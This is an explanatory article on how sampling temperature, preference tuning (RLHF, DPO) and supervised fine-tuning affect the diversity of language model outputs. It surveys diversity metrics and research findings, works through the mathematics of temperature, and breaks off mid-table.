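# How much diversity raising sampling temperature restores in preference-tuned language models

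## Temperature, preference tuning and how diversity is measured

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software builds an answer by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

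Most chat models have had further training on people's judgements of answers, which makes their answers better but also more alike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, give the example of asking for a summer trip destination in the US. When sampled repeatedly, the original model suggests a range of places, while the tuned model often converges on one. The simplest proposed remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random without changing the model. Experiments can test whether this restores the lost diversity, but the answer also depends on how diversity is defined.

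### Sampling and temperature

At each step the model outputs a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written $T$, is a number that divides the scores first:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} \;\propto\; p(i)^{1/T}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution at $T = 1$. Suppose the text so far is "For your summer trip, go to" and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. The token "of" is a mistake, since no sensible answer continues that way.

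| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 96.4% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Rome | 3.4% | 15% | 24.5% |
| Lima | 0.2% | 4% | 12.6% |
| of | 0.02% | 1% | 6.3% |

At $T = 2$ the ratio between any two token probabilities becomes its square root, so "Paris" goes from 80 times as likely as "of" to about 9 times as likely. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. The least likely tokens get the largest proportional boost, whether they are good or bad continuations. "Lima" becomes roughly three times as likely as before, and "of" six times.

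As $T$ approaches 0, the sampler always takes the top token, and as $T$ grows without limit, the distribution approaches a uniform draw from the whole vocabulary (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Diversity in Language Models*). In *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark for the variety of model answers, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) chose $T = 1$ as the best case for diversity because most commercial interfaces default to something more restrictive. Ordinary samplers apply temperature to each next-token distribution in turn, which differs from flattening the probabilities of complete answers.

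Practitioners often pair a high temperature with a truncation sampler, such as top-p or min-p. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. Both remove unlikely tokens, which include most of the nonsense but also some good rare answers. In the table, top-p at 90% and $T = 1$ removes both "of" and "Lima".

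### From base model to preference-tuned model

Pretraining yields a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with loosely related facts and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. The first step in tuning a base model this way is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example answers to example requests. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts, and contractors wrote the demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

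One method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers to the same prompt and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers usually assume that the odds depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Two answers with equal rewards are then equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. A learning algorithm then scores new answers with the reward model and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

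With nothing to restrain it, RLHF would push the model towards whichever single answer the reward model scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after tuning and its probability before, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty preserves diversity by preventing the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

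How well the KL penalty preserves diversity depends on its weight, $\beta$. If the starting model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers and the tuned model keeps only one of them, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46, so a reward advantage of half a point is enough to outweigh it. (The exact optimum, which is the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, would be less extreme.) The starting model is normally the supervised fine-tuned one, so the penalty doesn't restore variety that fine-tuning has already removed. Some recipes omit the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, has none.

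Preference tuning is now one of several stages of post-training. Lambert's account of recent recipes also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the distillation of several specialist models into one. Comparing a base model with a released chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. Researchers can isolate the effect of preference tuning only if the developers have published the intermediate checkpoints.

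### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually measure diversity by sampling a group of independent answers to each prompt, scoring each group and averaging the scores over prompts. For example, a request for a holiday city might produce the four answers "Visit Paris", "Go to Paris", "Try Paris" and "Visit Rome".

*Distinct n-grams* measure lexical diversity, or variety of wording. The score is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. The four answers contain five two-word sequences, all different, so they score 1, the maximum, although three of the four name the same city. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues divide instead by the number of unique sequences expected from a random draw of the same length. Even this corrected score can rise while diversity of meaning falls. On story prompts, it rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base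 model to 0.80 for the tuned Think model, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base score may be low because these samples used $T = 0.6$, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures.

The *number of semantic clusters* among k answers comes closer to measuring what users want. A classifier groups equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups, here two out of a possible four. The score depends on how equivalence is defined. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. Their classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs, which is decent, but any single count is still noisy. The count also ignores proportions, so nine answers of Paris and one of Rome score two, the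 same as five of each.

*Semantic entropy* takes the proportions into account. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) adds up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over wordings and only 0.33 over meanings. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. That is a stricter test than usefulness to a reader, and the two stories with different character names would presumably fail it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that needs only the answers and not the model's probabilities. This version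 gives 0.56 for the four holiday answers. The paper also reports a case where the clustering was too fine and separated "1998" from "1 October 1998".

The *effective number of answers* is easier to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives one answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the collision probability is 0.625 and the effective number of answers is 1.6. With ten equally likely answers, the effective number is ten.

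The other two measures don't use clusters. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. *Embedding distance* is the average distance between pairs of answers, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the Paris answers all have the same vector, and it is 0.5 from Rome's, the average for the four answers is 0.25. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines the *Vendi score* as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by the number of answers. The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and n when all n are completely dissimilar. For the four holiday answers, with the same distances, it is about 1.6.

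Friedman and Dieng point out that average pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If the kinds of answer are equally common and completely dissimilar, going from two kinds to four raises the average from about 0.5 to 0.75, and going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on data whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them and how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance is the most commonly used of the 21, but several others performed better on all three. Each dataset had 10,000 items, though, so the ranking may not hold for the 10 or 16 answers per prompt typical of work on sampling.

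None of these metrics measures whether an answer makes sense. In the temperature table above, the effective number of next tokens rises from 1.5 at $T = 1$ to 2.5 at $T = 2$, partly because the token "of" becomes more likely, even though it doesn't make sense there.

### Measuring quality

The easiest quality measure to compute is a *reward-model score*. Zhang and colleagues run each answer through a public reward model and map the result onto a scale from 1 to 10. A score like this probably favours tuned models somewhat, because they were trained to maximise something very similar.

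*Win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge may be a person or, more often now, another language model. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so some of a base model's apparent weakness is due to how it is prompted. In a *human rating*, people score each answer on a fixed scale. The other measures are meant to approximate human ratings, which are expensive enough that samples stay small.

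*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among ten equally likely options. Gibberish scores very high, but original phrasing also raises perplexity, and dull repetition lowers it, so it is better for detecting incoherence than for judging quality.

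Some scores combine quality with diversity. The utility score in *NoveltyBench* counts an answer's quality only if no earlier answer was equivalent, and gives each successive answer 0.8 times the weight of the one before. More often, researchers plot quality against diversity at a series of temperatures to find the quality-diversity frontier, the highest diversity a method reaches at each level of quality. Wang and colleagues summarize these plots with two scores, Coverage and Dominance.

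### Three meanings of "restoring diversity"

Someone who says that temperature restores a tuned model's diversity may mean any of three things, and they come apart easily.

An *entropy match* means that the tuned model's next-token probabilities are as spread out as the base model's. For a single distribution that has become too narrow, some temperature always produces a match, because raising $T$ raises the entropy smoothly towards its maximum, passing the base model's value. Entropy matching sets the temperature to that point and then compares the models' texts.

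A *count match* means that the tuned model gives as many different answers in k attempts as it did before preference tuning, counted as either clusters or effective answers. An entropy match does not guarantee a count match, because the added randomness may change only the phrasing. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between "Visit Paris", "Go to Paris" and "Try Paris" has plenty of entropy but gives only one distinct answer.

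Two models have a *distribution match* when they give the same answers at the same frequencies. Suppose the base model names Paris, Rome, Lima and Oslo 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the tuned model at a raised temperature names them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The two distributions have the same entropy and effective number, but Paris is the base model's most common answer and the tuned model's least common. If each city is a single token, changing the temperature can't fix this, because temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability.

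Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between two distributions' collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Distributions that match closely must therefore have similar collision probabilities, but distributions with similar collision probabilities need not match closely. In the four-cities example, the collision probabilities are identical even though the divergence is 0.46.

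When a reference distribution is available, Verine and colleagues separately measure precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. They stress that a higher temperature always raises entropy but does not always improve coverage.

The base model is a debatable reference because some of its variety comes from answers that miss the request, like the scraps of web text after George W. Bush, and restoring those would not be useful. For a few tasks, such as rolling a fair die, the right distribution is known in advance, so researchers can compare both models with that distribution instead.

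## How much diversity post-training removes at ordinary temperature

Post-training roughly halves the variety of meaning in a model's answers, and removes even more in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 stories per prompt from a base model and found a Vendi score of about 6.9, equivalent to nearly seven distinct stories. The chat models built on it scored about 2.6. Across 15 tasks, the average score fell from 3.4 to 1.8. These samples used T = 0.6, while most of the other measurements below used T = 1.

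It is less clear how much of this gap is worth closing, or which part of post-training causes it. People argued about the cause before they had good measurements.

### An early dispute about the cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, drew attention to mode collapse, which here means a strong bias towards particular answers or patterns. When Janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at T = 1, it gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question. Many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output soon became incoherent.

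Janus blamed RLHF, then had to add a correction because OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples rather than using RLHF.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a 2023 reply also from Conjecture, compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned without RLHF, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not share text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 as a random number, and on another prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The reply suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to its starting model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

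This evidence was thin because the entropy comparison used a handful of prompts and looked only at the probabilities of the next number. A later note in the post acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

One commenter objected that next-token entropy could miss the sameness readers notice, because a model can have many plausible words available at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts with embeddings. The reply's author had already tried this and given up because the embedding model placed similar completions far apart. Later researchers have measured both next-token choices and meaning, and found that both had narrowed.

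### Fewer choices at each token

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the first kind with what they call the branching factor. It is the exponential of the entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's complete answers to prompt $x$, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely next tokens. The researchers estimated the branching factor from 50 samples at T = 1, with top-p at 90%, for models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

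The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. The gap was often widest at the start of the answer, where tuning reduced the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 in an extreme case. Branching also tends to decline as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, branching jumped and then declined again, so the decline seems to come mostly from the model conditioning on its own text. Tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

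Differences in diversity that look small per token compound over a sentence. In one open RLHF pipeline, the branching factor on story prompts fell from 4.05 for the base model to 2.17 after preference tuning. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 1.2 million equally likely continuations and the tuned model about 2,300. Many of these would differ only in wording, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many different stories there are.

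Having fewer choices also makes a tuned model less sensitive to ordinary changes in sampling. Yang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions by changing the settings from T = 0.6 with top-p at 90% to T = 1 with no truncation. Accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The effect was weaker for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, where the base model fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and the tuned one from 63.0% to 50.5%.

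On the same questions at T = 0.6 with top-p at 90%, the two 70-billion-parameter models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28. The token-level gap can therefore nearly disappear when the task allows little variety and the temperature is low.

### Fewer meanings across answers

Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity of meaning through the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. Three families of models start from the same base. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

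The tasks included summarization, coding, mathematics, contested questions and stories from the WritingPrompts dataset. For most tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring. Average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct.

The Think and Instruct models also wrote better stories, according to a language-model judge that chose theirs over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept essentially all of the base model's variety on stories, but the judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Their training did not reward good fiction, so they are not evidence that a model can improve its stories and keep the variety.

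But diversity of wording, measured by the corrected n-gram score, rose from base to Think on ten of the 15 tasks, and four of the five where it fell were mathematics or coding. The low sampling temperature explains only part of the large rise on stories, because even at the settings its developers recommend, the base model scores 0.36 on them, less than half of the Think model's score.

The researchers also used a classifier that checks whether sentences from two answers imply or contradict each other. On its scale, 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. The base model's stories scored 1.16 and Think's scored 1.12, so by this measure post-training removed almost no diversity. But the classifier would probably count two stories with the same plot and different details as contradictory, even though a reader would find them repetitive.

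### Which stage removes the diversity

The intermediate checkpoints provide better data for revisiting the forum dispute. In the table, the Olmo 3 figures are changes in embedding distance as a share of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks. The other rows show how much branching factor fell on story prompts.

| Models | Source | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Later reinforcement learning |
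|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Yang and colleagues | −42% | −21% | – |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Yang and colleagues | −15% | −26% | – |
| Open RLHF pipeline | Yang and colleagues | −42% | −4% | – |

(The OLMo 2 preference-tuning figures may be relative to the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, but the larger stage is the same either way.)

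Supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than preference tuning in four of the five cases. This supports the reply's narrower claim that RLHF is not especially responsible for the loss, though preference tuning can remove a lot, as it did in the larger OLMo 2 model. In the open pipeline, DPO and PPO, the classic RLHF learning algorithm, had very similar effects. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers removed less diversity.

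An older paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), also found that the effect of preference tuning depends on the task. RLHF models wrote less varied summaries than supervised fine-tuned models, but the two did not differ meaningfully in diversity on instruction following. Both kinds of model had already been fine-tuned, so this comparison can't show how much diversity fine-tuning itself removed.

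The contents of the fine-tuning data seem to matter a great deal. Think's fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think checkpoint, trained on answers from a broader set of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The Instruct row's 38% is therefore the net loss after this partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues point out that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own, so the broader data may not explain the whole recovery.

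### Larger models lose more

Zhang and colleagues first reported in *NoveltyBench* that larger models keep less variety after tuning than smaller ones, even though they store information about more places, characters and kinds of story. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) extended the result in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by comparing released base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion.

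Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time" at T = 1 with no truncation. A language model then described every story with one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the imagery. The diversity score was the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes. It rose with model size among the base models and fell among the tuned ones, so the gap was widest for the largest models.

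Better prompting narrowed the diversity gap, but the tuned models remained well below the base models. Springer and colleagues had the tuned models either brainstorm ideas before writing or write as many as 32 stories in one context, with an instruction to make them different. The second method helped more, and for Llama it kept diversity roughly constant as model size increased.

The likely reason is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, and those data are narrower than the web. Among the models that Springer and colleagues trained, those that fit held-out fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They also fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics generated stories with less varied topics.

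The models trained for the paper had only supervised fine-tuning, so they help separate its effect from that of later stages. At 2.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered the average label entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. If the units are bits, as for the paper's training sets, the effective number of labels fell by about a factor of three. The drop in entropy did not grow steadily across the three model sizes, going from 1.38 to 1.83 and then 1.68. The evidence that larger models lose more diversity therefore comes mainly from the released Qwen and Llama pairs, whose developers used different data and several stages of training.

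### Why base models are hard to compare with tuned ones

All these numbers depend on the base model's sampling settings. A commenter on Janus's post observed that people usually lower a base model's temperature or truncate its distribution to get reasonable text. A base model sampled at T = 1 without truncation may therefore look more varied than it would in normal use. Part of the gap between the base and post-trained models would then be variety that users already give up to get reasonable text.

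In their main comparison, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend T = 1 with top-p at 70%. With the recommended settings, the base model's Vendi score was somewhat higher, at 3.9 overall and 7.9 on stories. The tuned models would probably also be more varied at T = 1, but the researchers did not run them there, so the gap at T = 1 could be larger or smaller than the one they report.

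They conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the collapse. But the only such change they tested on the tuned models was suppressing the Think models' written reasoning. This raised embedding distance on stories only slightly, to 0.25, less than half of the base model's. The small increase shows that the reasoning format is not the main cause of the collapse, but doesn't show what a higher temperature would do.

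Prompts are harder to match between base and tuned models than temperature is. A tuned model can take a request in the chat format it was trained on, while a base model needs text to continue. Springer and colleagues therefore started the base models' output with "Once upon a time". That works well for a fairy tale, but the base model still has to infer what kind of document it is writing, and differences in what it infers add variety. A tuned model given an explicit request for a story has less to infer.

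A few words can remove much of that uncertainty. Yang and colleagues had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, but the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers suggest that tuning mainly steers a model toward stylistic openings, such as "Sure", whose continuations were already narrow in the base model. Some of the fall may come from the experiment's design, since the tuned model took over where the base model was least certain. Still, a base model given the opening of a helpful answer is likely to seem less diverse than one given only the question.

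The last difficulty is that wrong answers also count as diversity. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both across all answers and across only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed mistakes, diversity among the correct answers would barely change.

The share of the lost diversity that was also missing among correct answers varied by task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Nearly all of the diversity lost on HumanEval had therefore come from programs that didn't work.

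Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can divide the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 in the same way. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic, and the judge's 97% preference for the tuned stories is consistent with that. Some of the base model's variety on stories is probably not worth restoring, but these measurements don't show how much.

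## What temperature can and cannot undo in a tuned distribution

When preference tuning fully succeeds, every answer's probability follows a short formula, so it is possible to calculate what a higher temperature does to it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, write out this optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

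$$\text{tuned}(y) \;\propto\; \text{base}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\text{base}(y)$ is its probability before preference tuning. The starting model is normally the fine-tuned one, so even perfectly reversing preference tuning would not restore the variety lost in fine-tuning. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its exact size.

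### Temperature weakens the reward and the base preferences together

It is simplest to start with whole-sequence temperature, which acts on the probabilities of complete answers. Raising the formula to the power $1/T$ gives

$$\text{tuned}_T(y) \;\propto\; \text{base}(y)^{1/T}\; e^{\,r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

Sampling at $T = 2$ halves the weight of the reward, as the user wanted, but it also halves the weight of the base model's log-probabilities, which tuning had left intact.

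Suppose a base model gives two good answers, A and B, with probability 45% each, and a bad answer, C, with probability 10%. The scaled reward, $r/\beta$, is 4 for A and 0 for B and C. The last column of the table shows a different remedy, which weakens only the reward.

| Answer | Base | Tuned, T = 1 | Tuned, T = 4 | Tuned, T = 5 | Reward cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 45% | 97.8% | 61.7% | 56.1% | 69.0% |
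| B (good) | 45% | 1.8% | 22.7% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| C (bad) | 10% | 0.4% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 5.6% |
| Effective number | 2.41 | 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.42 | 1.84 |

At $T = 4$, A is still 2.7 times as likely as B, although the base model gave them equal probability, and C is already above its base share. Tuning left the ratio of B to C at 4.5 to 1, but the higher temperature cut it to about 1.5 to 1. At $T = 5$, the effective number of answers matches the base model's almost exactly, yet the model still gives A more often than the base model did, and gives C, the bad answer, nearly twice as often.

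The damage depends on whether the reward also penalizes bad answers. If $r/\beta$ were −4 for C, its share at $T = 4$ would be 6%, below the base model's 10%. A good reward model would probably penalize most obvious mistakes, so the original example overstates the damage from errors that raters notice, though it is realistic for errors they miss.

The last column keeps $\text{base}(y)$ unchanged and divides only the reward by four. Lee and colleagues restate a result by Liu and colleagues (2024) that makes this possible without retraining. At each step, the sampler averages the two models' next-token scores, with weight $\lambda$ on the tuned model and $1 - \lambda$ on the base model. The result approximates a model tuned with the larger penalty $\beta/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the mixture becomes the base model, whereas a tuned model at ever higher temperatures approaches a uniform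 distribution over all possible answers. But the sampler has to run both models, and developers often don't release the base model.

The temperatures needed to offset the reward can be very high. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. It shows that if 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a model tuned at $\beta = 0.1$ from an indifferent starting point gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Recovering the raters' 80–20 split takes $T = 10$, or $T = 100$ if $\beta$ was 0.01. But sampling at $T = 10$ also shrinks a base model's thousandfold preference for one answer over another to a factor of two.

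Released models show gaps this large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts calling for a uniform choice, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some of these prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 in log-odds, which is more than a million to one. At $T = 2$, a gap of 14 is still about 1,100 to 1, and reducing it to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20.

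### The case where temperature works perfectly

Raising the temperature can exactly undo tuning that only sharpened the base distribution. If tuning raised every probability to the same power $\gamma$, so that $\text{tuned}(y) \propto \text{base}(y)^{\gamma}$, then setting $T = \gamma$ cancels the exponent and returns the base distribution.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences push tuning in this direction. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer a typical answer to an unusual one of the same quality, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. It uses the base model's log-probability to stand for typicality and writes the reward as

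$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \text{base}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (A further noise term depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\text{tuned}(y) \;\propto\; \text{base}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is constant, so only the sharpening remains, with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. Requests for jokes and stories often have many equally good answers, so a slight preference for familiar text can determine which ones the model favors, and a small $\beta$ magnifies this effect.

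If this is what happened, a higher temperature can restore variety while keeping much of the gain in quality. Suppose the base model names Paris 40% of the time, Rome 30% and Lima 20%, and produces nonsense the other 10%. Let $\gamma$ be 3, and let $r_{\text{true}}/\beta$ be 6 higher for each city than for nonsense. The tuned model then names Paris 65% of the time, Rome 27% and Lima 8%, with almost no nonsense. At $T = 3$, the three cities return to their original 4:3:2 ratio, while nonsense rises only to 1.5%.

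To measure $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and the researchers tested whether raters found the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with base probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical control for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

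This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, although two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of the effect may be real quality. The estimate is harder to turn into a temperature, because the fitted $\alpha$ of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, $\alpha$ has to be divided by 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a $\gamma$ of about 1.06, compared with 6.7 if $\alpha$ is not rescaled. Even a $\gamma$ of 1.06 can shift the odds between two long answers considerably, because their log-probabilities may differ by tens of units.

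Typicality is also only part of what raters reward. In *Verbalized Sampling*, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. If raters mostly rewarded typicality, this figure should be well above 62%, even with noisy labels. Tuning therefore probably also favours answers that the base model ranked low, and that part of the change isn't sharpening.

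### Matching the number of answers but not the answers

Skobelev and colleagues prove which distributions whole-sequence temperature can produce from any fixed starting distribution. Temperature divides the log-odds between every pair of answers by $T$, which keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so no temperature can undo a change that tuning made to that order.

Tuning can easily reorder answers when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.23 is enough to cancel a tenfold probability advantage in the base model. Under the usual model of rater choice, a lead of that size means raters prefer the higher-reward answer only 56% of the time.

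The effective number of answers is more flexible. For a model distribution $q$, it is

$$N(T) = \frac{\left(\sum_y q(y)^{1/T}\right)^2}{\sum_y q(y)^{2/T}}$$

Skobelev and colleagues show that $N(T)$ never falls as the temperature rises. Near $T = 0$ it approaches the number of answers tied for most probable, usually one. At very high temperatures it approaches the number of answers with nonzero probability. For four answers with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% at $T = 1$, $N(1)$ is 1.9, and changing the temperature can move $N(T)$ to any value between 1 and 4. Any target number between the two limits can therefore be matched by adjusting the temperature.

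How quickly the number grows depends on how much the log-probabilities vary. With $s = 1/T$, the proportional rate of growth is

$$\frac{d \log N}{d \log T} = 2s \int_{s}^{2s} \mathrm{Var}_{q_u}(\log q)\, du$$

where $q_u$ is the distribution proportional to $q^u$. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the variance is close to zero, and a modest increase in temperature does little. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the effective number rises from 1.05 at $T = 1$ to only 1.16 at $T = 1.4$, then to 1.41 at $T = 2$ and 2.19 at $T = 4$. This may help explain why Janus saw little change in text-davinci-002 at $T = 1.4$.

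The upper end of the interval is of little use for a language model. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the limit is a uniform distribution over all possible texts up to the maximum length. In practice, raising the temperature restores a rare answer only if that answer turns up in the number of samples someone is willing to draw. If a group of good but neglected answers has a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 at the chosen temperature, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

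A temperature can give the right number of answers but the wrong ones. Skobelev and colleagues illustrate this with an example of six outcomes, where the model's probabilities decline steadily while the target has peaks at both ends.

| Outcome | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38.6% | 30% |
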